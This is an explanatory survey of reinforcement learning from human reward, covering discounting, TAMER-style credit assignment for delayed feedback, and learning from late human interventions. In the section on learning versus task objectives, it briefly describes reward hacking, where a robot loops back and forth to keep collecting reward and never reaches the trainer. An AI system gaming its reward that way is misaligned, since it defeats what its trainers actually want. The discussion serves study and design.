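# Delayed and far-sighted human feedback in reinforcement learning: learning the human's reward alongside the agent's policy

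## What does it mean to train an agent with human reward?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions produce the most reward, a numeric signal. Usually a programmer writes the formula for the reward in advance, such as one point for each line cleared in Tetris or minus one for every second a robot takes to reach a door. In learning from human reward, a person called the trainer supplies the signal instead. The trainer watches the agent and expresses approval or disapproval by pressing a button, saying "yes" or "no", or giving any other response that a computer can turn into a positive or negative number. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, call this shaping, a term from B. F. Skinner's work on animal learning. In their account, the difficulty is that the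 agent has to find the best way to do a task from occasional numbers that only correlate with the trainer's opinion of its recent behavior.

Training with human reward is appealing because the trainer doesn't need to know how to program, or even how to do the task. For example, someone who can't fly a helicopter can still tell a steady hover from a bad one.

According to *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the first software agent to learn from both reward and punishment was Cobot, a character in the text-based online community LambdaMOO. In *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues logged 3,171 reward and punishment events from 254 users over five months of 2000. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal had 18 people use a mouse to give a simulated robot rewards between −1 and 1, and 17 of them taught it to bake a cake.

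### A training session

Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, ran maze experiments over the web that illustrate what a trainer does. They recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online jobs, and gave each person a cartoon robot in a maze of 30 cells. The robot moved up, down, left or right about every 0.8 seconds, and the shortest route from the start to the water took 19 moves. They told each trainer to teach the robot to find the water as fast as possible, and paid 25% more to the trainers of the best half of the robots.

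Each participant first steered the robot to the water three times with the arrow keys. Then the arrow keys stopped working, and the participant could only send reward with the slash key, which made the screen flash blue, or punishment with the z key, which made it flash red. Participants learned from an instructional video that rapid presses made a stronger signal and that small delays did not matter. Knox and Stone did not tell them that each press counted as +1 or −1. The real session followed a practice round. In the first of these experiments, it lasted until the robot had reached the water five times or made 300 moves, about four minutes.

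Suppose the robot heads into a dead end and the trainer taps z. The program lowers its prediction of the reward for that move in that cell. Once another move has a higher predicted reward, the simplest kind of agent switches to it, and the trainer sees the robot behave differently the next time it reaches that cell. Nobody told the participants what deserved a reward. Some might reward every move they would have made themselves, while others might reward the robot only when it reached the water, and the same algorithm had to work for both.

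### States, actions and return

Researchers usually describe such a task as a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present situation and the agent's action. *Reinforcement Learning*, a Princeton thesis (Ding, 2026), lists the standard components of such a process, and the maze has an example of each.

A state, s, describes the agent's situation, which in the maze is the cell the robot occupies. An action, a, is one of the choices open to the agent in that state. The transition model, T(s, a, s′), gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. In the maze, a move into an open cell succeeds, and a move into a wall leaves the robot where it was. The reward function, R(s, a), assigns a number to taking action a in state s. A policy, π, is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and learning means improving that rule.

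Improving it by what measure? The usual answer is the return, which counts present and future reward together but gives less weight to reward that lies further off. The discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much less. It multiplies each reward once for every step that reward lies in the future, so the return from time t is

Gₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + γ³ rₜ₊₃ + …

Two further quantities follow from this one. The value function, V(s), is the return to expect when the agent starts in state s and follows its policy. The action value, Q(s, a), is the return to expect when it takes action a in state s and follows the policy afterwards. A single equation ties them together:

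Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′)

The sum runs over every possible next state s′. The first term is the immediate reward, and the second is all the reward after it.

The choice of γ can change which action is better. Suppose one action earns 1 immediately and nothing later, while another earns nothing immediately and then 1 on each of the next three steps. At γ = 0, the first action is better, with a return of 1 compared to 0. At γ = 0.9, the second is better, with a return of 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729, or about 2.44, compared to 1. The two returns are equal at a γ of about 0.54.

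The literature calls an agent with γ = 0 myopic, or short-sighted, because it maximises only immediate reward. The second term of the equation is then zero, so the action value equals the reward. Knox and Stone point out that this makes programming much easier, because the agent only has to predict a number from labelled examples, which is ordinary supervised learning, a field with more tools. A far-sighted agent, with γ near 1, also has to work out long chains of consequences.

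### How far ahead a discount factor reaches

A discount factor γ applies per step, so how far ahead it reaches in seconds depends on how long a step lasts. If a step lasts d seconds, reward t seconds ahead is weighted by γ^(t/d). Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the rule of thumb that an agent behaves roughly as if it expected to live for 1/(1 − γ) steps. With 0.1-second steps and a γ of 0.95, that is 20 steps, or about two seconds.

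| γ | Length of a step | Weight of reward one second ahead | Rough horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 5 milliseconds | 0.134 | 0.5 seconds |
| 0.95 | 100 milliseconds | 0.60 | 2 seconds |
| 0.7 | 800 milliseconds | 0.64 | 2.7 seconds |
| 0.99 | 800 milliseconds | 0.99 | 80 seconds |

The top row shows the settings Pilarski and colleagues used in 2011 to train the controller of a prosthetic arm from human reward. Their discount factor of 0.99 is high for a single step, but a second contains 200 of their 5-millisecond steps, so reward one second ahead is weighted by 0.99^200, or about 0.134. In the maze, where a second holds little more than one step, the same discount factor hardly reduces the weight of reward one second ahead. Measured in seconds, a maze agent with γ = 0.7 is more far-sighted than the arm controller was. Discount factors from different studies are therefore hard to compare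 without knowing the step lengths.

The length of the task matters too. At the start of the maze, the reward for the last of the 19 moves has 83% of its full weight if γ = 0.99, but less than 0.2% if γ = 0.7. At γ = 0.7, a reward at the water therefore has practically no effect on the first move.

How far the return extends also depends on whether the task ends. An episodic task ends when the agent reaches a terminal state, and no later reward counts towards that attempt. A continuing task never ends, so the agent can keep earning reward after it reaches the goal. In Knox and Stone's episodic version of the maze, the attempt ended when the robot reached the water, and the sum of rewards stopped there. In the continuing version, reaching the water sent the robot back to the start, and reward from the next trip counted towards the value of moves on the current one. A trainer would see much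 the same thing on the screen in both cases, because the difference is in how the agent calculates the return. A continuing task needs a γ below 1, because an endless stream of positive reward would otherwise add up to infinity. At γ = 0.99, a steady reward of 1 per step adds up to 100.

### Learning objective and task objective

Knox and Stone distinguish the learning objective from the task objective. The learning objective is the quantity that the agent's algorithm maximises, such as the return from human reward at a chosen γ. The task objective is what the trainer wants done, such as having the robot find the water quickly, and the agent has access to it only through the trainer's key presses. Every training session can therefore be scored on both objectives, and the two scores may disagree badly.

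In Knox and Stone's example, a trainer who wants a robot to come to her rewards every step towards her and gives no reward otherwise. If the learning objective is the undiscounted sum of all future reward, and the task ends when the robot arrives, the policy with the highest return never reaches her. Arriving would end the reward, whereas the robot can collect it indefinitely by stepping back and then forward again, a loop they call a positive circuit. A short-sighted agent would walk straight to her, because at each moment the rewarded step is the one towards her.

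A short-sighted agent can also fail. If the same trainer rewarded only the arrival, an agent with γ = 0 would have no reason to prefer one move over another until it was one step away from her. Each learning objective suits one way of giving reward and fails with the other.

The gap also appears in data. Knox and Stone took records of 19 people who had trained an agent on mountain car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. They built a fixed predictor of each trainer's reward and had a second algorithm maximise the predicted reward under different discount factors. With γ = 1, the agents for all 19 trainers reached the 400-step limit, the worst possible score. For all 19, those agents also collected more predicted human reward per attempt than agents with γ = 0. The original trainers had been working with a short-sighted agent and might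 have rewarded a far-sighted one differently, so the results are better evidence of a mismatch between predicted human reward and task performance than of a general problem with far-sighted learning.

The two scores diverged in the opposite direction for Cobot. Isbell and colleagues found that its average reward fell over the five months, even though it had learned the preferences of users who expressed clear ones. Satisfied users tended to stop giving feedback and others got bored, so the drop in reward did not necessarily mean that Cobot was getting worse.

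Murphy uses the term reward hacking for any case in which an agent maximises a badly specified reward and does something its user never wanted. The robot that never arrives is a similar case, but its trainer judged each step fairly, and the problem came from the designer's decision to add up those signals without discounting. Knox and Stone therefore make the designer responsible for choosing a discount factor that suits the reward people naturally give. They acknowledge that trainers adapt to the agent they are training and can be instructed beforehand. Only experiments can determine how far trainers can adapt.

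### Two things called a model

The word "model" has two senses in this work. The human reward model, R̂_H(s, a), is learned and predicts the human reward for taking an action in a state; the hat marks it as an estimate. The transition model, T, predicts which state the action will lead to. The equation for action value uses both, with R̂_H replacing R in the first term and T appearing in the second.

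The human reward model and the transition model go wrong for different reasons. If the trainer decides that the robot should go somewhere else, the human reward model is out of date, but the transition model is as good as before. If somebody walls up a corridor, the transition model is wrong whatever the trainer thinks. An agent can also learn about walls by bumping into them with nobody watching, whereas it needs a trainer to learn the human reward model. Knox and Stone suspected in 2009 that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, in which case the human reward model would have to keep changing to match.

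Standard vocabulary blurs the distinction. Murphy uses "model-based reinforcement learning" to mean learning the transitions and the reward function, then computing a policy from them. Ding likewise describes a world model as predicting both dynamics and rewards. Knox and Stone's maze agents are model-based in roughly this sense, but they learned only the human reward model, because the programmers had given them the transitions.

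Knox and Stone (2008) introduced TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), in which an agent learns to predict human reward and takes the action with the highest prediction. Cobot and the cake-baking robot had fed human reward into a conventional learning algorithm, whereas TAMER builds an explicit model of it, so the agent can carry on after the trainer has left. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classes the method as reward replacement, since predicted human reward replaces any reward from the task itself. TAMER maximises only immediate reward, which Knox and Stone justified by assuming that a trainer who approves of an action has already considered its later consequences. If so, the algorithm need not consider them again. TAMER must still match each reward to the action the trainer was judging, because the agent may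 have moved on to another action before the trainer presses the key.

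## How is late feedback matched to the action it judges?

Even an attentive trainer responds late, because she has to see what the agent did, judge it and press a key. Knox, Stone and Breazeal, in *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, assume that the delay comes entirely from forming and communicating the judgment. If so, the agent only has to search the last second or so of its behavior for the action she was judging, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning a reward may depend on anything the agent has done since the task began.

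Papers in this literature usually assume that feedback arrives 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the action it judges. This range goes back to a 1984 study by the psychologist William Hockley, who timed people as they searched a display or their memory for an item. In 2009, Knox and Stone reproduced some of Hockley's response times to support the lower limit, since hardly anyone responds in under 0.2 seconds. The upper limit has less support. Knox and Stone set it at 0.6 seconds for mountain car, and Knox, Stone and Breazeal later used 0.8, but the time axis of Hockley's plots runs to 1.6.

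Hockley's results also give reason to doubt that one range fits every judgment. People took longer on average when they had more items to search. In the visual task, the whole distribution of response times shifted later. In the memory task, the fastest responses took about as long as before, but the slow ones got slower. If judging an agent is similar, a trainer will take longer to respond to a move she has to think about than to an obvious blunder.

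### When a fraction of a second matters

Whether the delay in feedback matters depends on how fast the agent acts. In Tetris, the agent placed less than one piece per second, so trainers could easily reward a single placement, and Knox and Stone credited each reward to the latest one. In mountain car, the agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, so it had usually taken several more actions by the time the trainer pressed a key. Knox and Stone did not look for the exact threshold, but in their experience trainers can label each action when actions are several seconds apart and cannot when there are several per second.

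The web maze from the previous section lies in between, with a move about every 0.8 seconds. Suppose a trainer's delay is equally likely to be anything from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, and she presses a key halfway through a move. The probability is then 1/3 that she is judging the current move and 2/3 that she is judging the previous one.

A programmer can slow down a simulation until the feedback delay no longer matters, but this may change the nature of the task, and it isn't possible with a real helicopter in flight.

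### TAMER's credit rule

For fast tasks, Knox and Stone divide each reward among recent steps according to how likely the trainer is to have meant each one. They assume that the trainer judges exactly one step with each key press, although the agent can't tell which. Let f(x) be a probability density for the delay, so the area under f between two values of x is the probability that the delay falls between them. Steps are numbered backwards from the key press, so step 1 is the most recent. Step i began tᵢ seconds before the press and ended tᵢ₋₁ seconds before it, with t₀ = 0.

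The press judges step i if the delay falls between tᵢ₋₁ and tᵢ. The probability of that is the step's credit:

cᵢ = ∫ f(x) dx, from x = tᵢ₋₁ to x = tᵢ

The credits add up to 1 because together they cover every possible delay. If f is uniform between a and b seconds, a step's credit is the number of seconds it overlaps that window, divided by b − a.

In mountain car, the steps lasted 0.15 seconds and the window ran from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds before the press, a width of 0.4 seconds. If a press arrives just as a step ends, that step covers the last 0.15 seconds, too recent for anyone to have responded to, so its credit is 0. The step before it lasted from 0.30 to 0.15 seconds before the press and overlaps the window by 0.1 seconds, so its credit is 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. The two steps before that lie entirely inside the window and get 0.15/0.4 each, or 0.375. If the press had come 0.05 seconds later,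 the same four steps would have received 0, 0.375, 0.375 and 0.25.

The assumption that each press has a single target will sometimes be wrong. Knox and Stone expected this to do little harm, because the rule spreads credit over neighboring steps anyway. A more serious limitation is that the rule assigns credit by timing alone. If the car reverses at the wrong moment, that step gets no more credit than an uneventful one beside it, even though the trainer was almost certainly judging the reversal.

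### Fitting the model to a blend, or to each step

Once the program has calculated the credits, it has to update the human reward model. Knox and Stone describe each step by a list of numeric features and predict human reward as a weighted sum of them. When a reward h arrives, their 2009 algorithm multiplies the features of each recent step by that step's credit, adds up the results and makes a single prediction for the blend. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the error

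h − Σ cᵢ R̂_H(sᵢ, aᵢ)

If no reward arrives, the algorithm changes nothing, because the trainer may be distracted or already satisfied.

Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, replaced the weighted sum with a deep neural network and also changed how the credits enter. Deep TAMER compares the prediction for each step with the full reward, and the credit only determines how much that comparison counts. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is for one step

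cᵢ [R̂_H(sᵢ, aᵢ) − h]²

The two rules can produce different updates from the same reward. Suppose a reward of +1 arrives, three steps have credits of 0.25, 0.375 and 0.375, and the model predicts 4, 0 and 0 for them. The blended prediction is 0.25 × 4 = 1, which matches the reward, so the 2009 algorithm doesn't change the model. Deep TAMER compares each prediction with the reward separately, so it moves all three towards 1.

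A little algebra shows how the two rules are related. Write m for the blended prediction, Σ cᵢ R̂_H(sᵢ, aᵢ). Because the credits add up to 1,

Σ cᵢ [R̂_H(sᵢ, aᵢ) − h]² = (h − m)² + Σ cᵢ [R̂_H(sᵢ, aᵢ) − m]²

The left side is Deep TAMER's loss summed over the recent steps. On the right, the first term is the squared error of the 2009 algorithm, and the second measures how much the predictions differ from one another. In the example, the first term is 0 and the second is 3. Deep TAMER's loss therefore also penalizes predicting different rewards for steps that occur close together.

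If a press judges only one step, Deep TAMER's sum is the expected squared error of the prediction for that step, which is a sensible thing to minimize. It also discourages extreme predictions like the 4 above. But it assigns part of a bad action's punishment to any harmless action that regularly occurs just before or after it. Under the 2009 rule, the model can assign all the blame to the bad action if the trainer's other rewards provide enough evidence to separate the two. Warnell and colleagues suggest that their loss better reflects the idea that a reward applies to individual steps, but they did not test it separately from their other changes.

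### Deep TAMER on Atari Bowling

Warnell and colleagues tested Deep TAMER on the Atari game *Bowling*, in which the player positions a character, releases the ball and can make it spin once on its way to the pins. The agent chose one of four actions about every 50 milliseconds. Credit for each reward was spread evenly over the period from 0.2 to 4 seconds before it, a much wider window than in mountain car. This window covered 76 steps, so each step received a credit of only about 0.013.

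The state consisted of the two latest screen images, or 51,200 numbers. Fifteen minutes of feedback is far too little to train a network from scratch on inputs that large. Before collecting any feedback, Warnell and colleagues therefore trained part of the network to compress each state to 100 numbers, using images from random play. Only the small remaining part had to learn from the trainer's feedback.

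Deep TAMER also trains on each reward more than once. It stores every reward, along with the steps that have nonzero credit for it, in a replay buffer, a memory of old examples for further training. It updates the human reward model whenever a new reward arrives, and also every 10 steps using examples from the buffer. Trainers gave a reward about once every 25 steps, so in 100 steps the model received about four updates from new rewards and 10 from old ones.

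Nine people each played two games, practiced giving feedback for 10 minutes and then trained a new agent for 15. On average, the agents passed the trainers' own scores after seven minutes and those of a professional game tester after 15. Six of the nine trainers produced an agent that played better than they did. Two standard deep reinforcement learning methods learned nothing useful in the same 15 minutes, and the original TAMER also failed in nine other training runs. Warnell and colleagues attribute TAMER's failure mainly to its linear model, which is too simple for raw images. The result is therefore good evidence for the whole package, but little evidence about which way of using the credits is better. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) adds that Deep TAMER struggled in later tests in more complex three-dimensional environments.

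### Adding rewards into one label

Knox (2012), in *Learning from Human-Generated Reward*, a doctoral dissertation, developed a variant that organizes the calculation around the step instead of the reward. As Poole and Lee set it out, each step collects its share of every reward that arrives after it. The sum of those shares becomes the label, the number that the model should predict for that step:

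label for step t = Σ (credit of step t for a reward) × (value of that reward)

The sum includes every later reward that could refer to the step. Poole and Lee call this "delay-weighted, aggregate reward" and the 2009 rule "delay-weighted, individual reward". "Individual" means that the 2009 algorithm handles one reward at a time, even though it blends several steps.

Suppose a mountain car trainer presses the positive key at the end of step 4 and again at the end of step 5. With the earlier credits, the first press gives 0.375 each to steps 1 and 2 and 0.25 to step 3. The second gives 0.375 each to steps 2 and 3 and 0.25 to step 4. The labels for steps 1 to 5 are 0.375, 0.75, 0.625, 0.25 and 0. Two quick presses produce higher labels than one, so a trainer can express stronger approval by tapping faster. Under the 2009 rule, each press is a separate example with a target of +1, so a second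 press repeats the first instead of adding to it. Under the aggregate rule, the agent has to wait briefly before finishing a step's label, until any reward that might refer to that step has had time to arrive.

Knox and colleagues used this variant to train Nexi, a wheeled robot, to perform behaviors such as approaching an object or turning away from it. They assumed that the delay was uniformly distributed between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds. Nexi's actions lasted 1.5 or 2.5 seconds, so a reward was ambiguous only if it came within the first 0.8 seconds of an action. After that, the current action received all the credit.

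The robot also added a delay, because Nexi needed time to accelerate when it switched actions. The trainer therefore saw each new action some time after the program had recorded its start, and a reward for what the trainer saw could go to the wrong action even if the estimate of human response time was accurate. Knox and colleagues made each action long enough for a trainer to see and judge it. They also had the robot repeat its previous action whenever several actions had the same predicted reward, which reduced ambiguous changes early in training. Nearly all their failed sessions came from mismatches between what the robot was doing or sensing and the trainer's beliefs about it, but the most common cause was a lost tracking signal, which was unrelated to timing.

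### Fixed shifts and eligibility traces

The simplest alternative to a delay density is a fixed shift. When the program reads a reward at the start of step t, it gives all the credit to step t − d. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) includes a version of TAMER with d = 2. A shift is easy to program, but the delay it represents depends on the length of a step. Two steps last 0.3 seconds in mountain car but only 0.1 seconds in *Bowling*, which is too short for a person to respond. A shift also can't represent a delay that varies. If mountain car trainers respond after anything from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds, the best shift picks the right step only 37.5% of the time for a press at the end of a step.

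An eligibility trace is a fading record of recent actions. At every step, the program multiplies the record by a number λ between 0 and 1, then adds an entry for the newest action. When a reward arrives, the program adjusts each action in proportion to what is left of its entry, so an action k steps back counts λᵏ times as much as the newest one. COACH, an algorithm that changes the policy directly without a human reward model, uses such a trace. Each entry records the policy change that would make that action more likely, so a positive reward makes all the recent actions more likely.

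The table shows how each of these rules divides a reward that arrives at the end of a 150-millisecond step. The λ of 0.7 is illustrative, and its shares are scaled to add up to 1.

| Rule | 0–0.15 s before | 0.15–0.30 s | 0.30–0.45 s | 0.45–0.60 s | Earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform delay, 0.2–0.6 s | 0 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0 |
| Uniform delay, 0.2–4 s | 0 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.89 |
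| Fixed shift, d = 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Eligibility trace, λ = 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.24 |

The trace gives the most credit to the newest step, which the trainer can't have judged yet. That works for a reward that a program calculates instantly, but a person takes time to respond. A designer can fix this by combining the two devices and starting the trace a few steps back.

### What a wrong delay costs

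The choice of density made a clear difference in *Bowling*. Warnell and colleagues compared their uniform window, whose lower end they give as 0.28 seconds in this comparison, with a gamma density that Knox and Stone had used as an illustration in 2009. The gamma density rises quickly and then tails off, with a mean of 0.56 seconds. Agents trained with it did worse. The trainers tended to wait until the pins fell, so their rewards came 2 to 4 seconds after the throw or spin they were judging. The uniform window assigns more than half of its credit to delays that long, but the gamma density assigns only about 1%, so nearly all of its credit went to moments when the decisive action was already over. The comparison was small, with nine trainers for one density and eight for the other, but this difference in credit is good reason to expect the same result in a larger one.

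A window that is too wide is usually a less serious mistake than one that ends too early. If the true delay is 0.2 to 0.6 seconds and the window extends to 4 seconds, the right step in mountain car gets a credit of about 0.04 instead of 0.375. Learning is slower, but the right step still gets some credit, and the steps around it vary from one reward to the next. If the window ends too early, the right step gets no credit, and the same error recurs with every further reward.

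Experiments with people can't fully settle how to match late feedback to actions, because nobody knows which action a trainer had in mind. Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018), in *DQN-TAMER*, avoided this problem by replacing the trainer with a program. Their agent had to find a goal in an 8 by 8 maze, starting five moves away. The maze gave a reward of +1 at the goal and −0.01 per move. The simulated trainer gave +1 for a move that brought the agent closer and −1 for any other, and it sometimes gave no response. The trainer's feedback arrived immediately with probability 0.3, one step late with probability 0.6 and two steps late with probability 0.1, an average delay of 0.8 steps.

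Arakawa and colleagues compared four agents in a maze. The first was a deep Q-network (DQN), which learns action values from the maze's reward alone. The second added the human reward to the maze's reward as if there were no delay. The third was Deep TAMER, and the fourth was their own DQN-TAMER. Without delay, the second agent did better than the plain DQN. With an average delay of less than one step, it did only about as well as the DQN. They write that ignoring the delay can make feedback harmful, but the maze results they describe show only that the benefit was lost.

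DQN-TAMER keeps the two kinds of reward apart. It learns action values Q from the maze and a human reward model from the trainer, and chooses the action with the highest value of

α_q Q(s, a) + α_h R̂_H(s, a)

The weight α_h shrinks at every step, so the trainer guides the agent's early exploration and the maze's own reward gradually takes over. Arakawa and colleagues deliberately gave the human reward model the wrong delay distribution, with a probability of one third each for zero, one and two steps. DQN-TAMER still did best of the four methods. It kept improving after the simulated trainer left at 30 attempts, while Deep TAMER stagnated because it had no other source of reward.

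This is encouraging for designers who have to guess the delay, but the test was easy because the assumed window contained every possible delay and only the probabilities within it were wrong. Arakawa and colleagues did not run DQN-TAMER with the correct probabilities, so how much the wrong ones hurt performance is unknown. Some of DQN-TAMER's robustness must come from the maze's reward, which arrives on time whatever the trainer does. Poole and Lee also question how well simulated feedback represents people, who give more positive than negative reward.

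### Recent work on timing

In 2021, Poole and Lee wrote that the best choice of delay density was unclear and largely unexplored. Research that estimates a separate delay for each trainer is still hard to find, and recent systems have mostly changed the form of the feedback instead. In *GUIDE* (2024), the trainer gives a continuous value at every decision step, which the system converts into a steady stream of reward. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) treats such a value as an evaluation of a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions, so the exact step matters less. In both formats, people still take time to respond, so the value at any moment reflects what the trainer saw a little earlier.

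Some robotics research examines human delay, but for corrections and guidance rather than approval. *CARE* (2026), on robots that transport things under a human operator's guidance, tests operator delays of 0, 0.5, 1 and 2 seconds without retraining the learned models. Longer delays affected task completion less than they affected how often the robot stalled or lost track of the operator. A system's success rate can therefore make it look robust to delay when the interaction is already getting worse.

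*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) treats when a person intervenes as evidence of what they think of the robot's behavior. On this view, a late correction may mean that the behavior was acceptable until then, and a program that subtracted a standard reaction time would discard useful information. This view also complicates any attempt to measure a trainer's delay in advance. A designer could ask each trainer to press a key whenever the agent makes an obvious mistake, and fit a probability density to the measured delays. That density would fit quick judgments well, but would probably underestimate the delay for moves that take some thought to judge.

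## What if the person responds only after the consequences appear?

A trainer may also respond late because she hasn't made up her mind. She may be waiting to see whether the agent recovers, the errors may be too small to notice until they add up, or she may be looking elsewhere. Such delays can last many seconds, and their length depends on what the agent does in the meantime. TAMER's credit rule can't represent this, because its delay density is the same after an obvious blunder as after a slow drift off course. *Delayed Homomorphic Reinforcement Learning for Environments with Delayed Feedback* (Lee, Kim and Han, 2026) studies a different problem, in which sensing, actuation and communication delays force the agent itself to act on outdated information.

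Much of the research on late judgment concerns interventions, in which a person takes control of the agent, steers it out of trouble and hands control back. An intervention implies disapproval of something the agent did earlier, even though the person gives no numerical reward. It therefore raises the same question of which action was at fault.

### When people step in

Some methods treat an intervention as a judgment of the current action. *Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving* (2021) penalizes only the step at which the person takes over. In *RLIF* (2023), simulated experts step in with a set probability when their own action at that moment is better than the agent's by a large enough margin.

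Real people seem to respond to a longer stretch of behavior. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot arm on three tasks, in 24 training runs. For each task, the researchers separately trained a reference value function, V*, which estimates how close the robot is to success. When people took over, the robot's progress over the last k steps, V*(sₜ) − V*(sₜ₋ₖ), had stalled or turned negative, but its current action was about as good relative to the best one available as at other times.

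A model based on stalled progress predicted 61% of the interventions in held-out data, compared with 45% for a model based on bad individual actions. But only 17.5% of the interventions the first model predicted actually happened, so stalled progress explains only part of the timing. The protocol may also have contributed to the result, because participants were supposed to step in when the robot was failing or making too little progress.

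### Learning from Delayed Interventions

*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) examines what an agent fails to learn when an expert intervenes late. In the paper's example, a robot veers off its path towards a tree. If the expert takes over just before the collision, the robot learns how to avoid a tree at close range, but not how to stay on the path. The paper's method, Learning from Delayed Interventions (LfDI), is designed to identify which earlier actions led to the takeover.

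They assume that the expert privately assigns each action an error, c*(s, a), and keeps a running total over the last w steps. The expert steps in at step t if

Σ c*(sᵢ, aᵢ) > α, summed from i = t − w to i = t

The threshold α is the amount of error the expert will tolerate. Suppose w is 30 and a car's drift adds 0.2 to the error at each step. An attentive expert with α = 1 takes over at the sixth step, when the total reaches 1.2. A distracted expert with α = 3 takes over at the sixteenth, when ten more actions could be responsible. If the drift adds only 0.03 per step, neither expert steps in, because the 31 steps in the sum add up to 0.93. A single serious error can exceed the threshold at once, so the rule also covers prompt interventions.

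LfDI never observes c*. It compares segments, which are stretches of behavior of length w, and ranks segment i as worse than segment j if

- segment i ended in an intervention,
- segment j did not, and
- αᵢ ≥ αⱼ.

The ranking follows from the threshold rule because the total error in segment i is above αᵢ, which is at least αⱼ, and the total error in segment j is at most αⱼ. Without the third condition, the ranking could be wrong. For example, a segment where an attentive expert stepped in at a total error of 1.2 may be better than one where a distracted expert tolerated a total error of 2.8.

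LfDI then uses a standard method for learning from comparisons to train a cost function, c(s, a), whose totals reproduce these rankings. If steering towards the edge of the road often comes before interventions, while braking for traffic is equally common in both kinds of segment, the simplest way to reproduce the rankings is to give the steering a high cost. The cost function can therefore identify a mistake made well before the takeover, even though nobody labels the individual steps.

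Many cost functions fit the rankings, including unrealistic ones. Zhu and colleagues therefore also add random noise to the expert's actions and train the cost function to predict the size of the noise. The final policy imitates the expert wherever the expert was in control. It also minimizes the predicted cost in every state, including those where the car was drifting and the expert gave no demonstration.

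### Thresholds that the experts report themselves

The comparison rule needs to know α, and LfDI gets it by asking the expert after each intervention. The expert chooses from four levels:

1. The agent made a minor mistake, such as a small deviation.
2. It made a significant mistake, such as one that would lead to a crash within 10 steps.
3. It was about to fail unless someone intervened immediately.
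4. It had already crashed, or the expert took over too late to prevent failure.

These levels describe how bad the situation had become, which is easier to judge than how many steps late the intervention was. Zhu and colleagues assume that experts know this in hindsight, but did not check the reports against an independent measure. The rule also needs a threshold for segments without an intervention, where there is no action to ask the expert about.

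The researchers gave experts a target threshold for each attempt and raised it as the policy improved, on the theory that people come to trust a better agent and pay less attention. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* cites some evidence against this theory, an earlier study by the same group in which people tended to step in earlier, sometimes unnecessarily, when a robot seemed more competent. Still, delays occurred naturally in Zhu and colleagues' driving tests, where the expert sometimes failed to react in time and sometimes appeared to be waiting for the car to recover.

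### Driving and humanoid tests

People acted as the experts in all three driving tests, which used a simple two-dimensional traffic simulator. Zhu and colleagues do not report how many people took part. They compared LfDI with HG-DAgger, which only imitates the expert; with Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), which treats states shortly before an intervention as bad; and with a method that learned from direct comparisons between pairs of segments. An attempt failed if the car left the road, drove on the wrong side or hit another vehicle.

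| Test and measure | LfDI | HG-DAgger | EIL | Direct comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, distance in simulator units | 928 | 510 | 130 | 513 |
| Highway, failures | 34% | 85% | 100% | 83% |
| Roundabout, completed | 72.2% | 61.2% | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Roundabout, failures | 23.6% | 36.2% | 29.9% | 31.9% |
| Intersection, completed | 51.3% | 52.0% | 48.1% | 50.5% |
| Intersection, failures | 39.9% | 44.9% | 43.8% | 45.5% |

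LfDI's advantage was largest on the highway, where it also had the most data (over 2,200 interventions). At the intersection, it reduced failures but did not complete the turn more often. Other cars sometimes crashed and blocked the road there, which limited how well any method could do. EIL did poorly when Zhu and colleagues had it treat all 30 steps before an intervention as bad, which suggests that many of those steps were harmless.

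Further highway tests show how much LfDI depends on each source of information. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the experts' reports with the target thresholds, the distance fell to 706 and the failure rate rose to 58%. Even without the reports, LfDI did better than the other methods. It also used extra attempts that nobody supervised, with every failure automatically assigned to level 4. Without those attempts, it traveled 833 units and failed 50% of the time. In comparisons without the noise training, the distance was 381 and the failure rate was 99%.

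In the fourth test, a simulated humanoid has to move without falling. The humanoid is too hard for a person to control, so Zhu and colleagues replaced the human expert with a trained policy and measured error as the squared difference between its action and the agent's. With 150 interventions, LfDI earned an average reward of 3,863, compared with 3,739 for direct comparisons and 3,344 for HG-DAgger. The standard deviations were above 300, so the lead over direct comparisons is only weak evidence that LfDI is better. The simulated expert also followed the threshold rule exactly, so this test doesn't show whether people do.

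The humanoid test is more useful for measuring the harm from delay. Zhu and colleagues trained HG-DAgger on equal-sized sets of expert data with different average delays. Its reward was 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with medium ones and 3,343 with long ones.

### When a rescue makes earlier mistakes look good

A late intervention can also cause a mistake to be rewarded. Robots often receive a single reward for completing a task. If a robot arm fumbles a grasp and a person then takes over and completes the task, ordinary reinforcement learning can pass the reward back to all the earlier actions, including the fumble. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a discount factor of 0.98, so an action 20 steps before the reward can still receive 67% of it.

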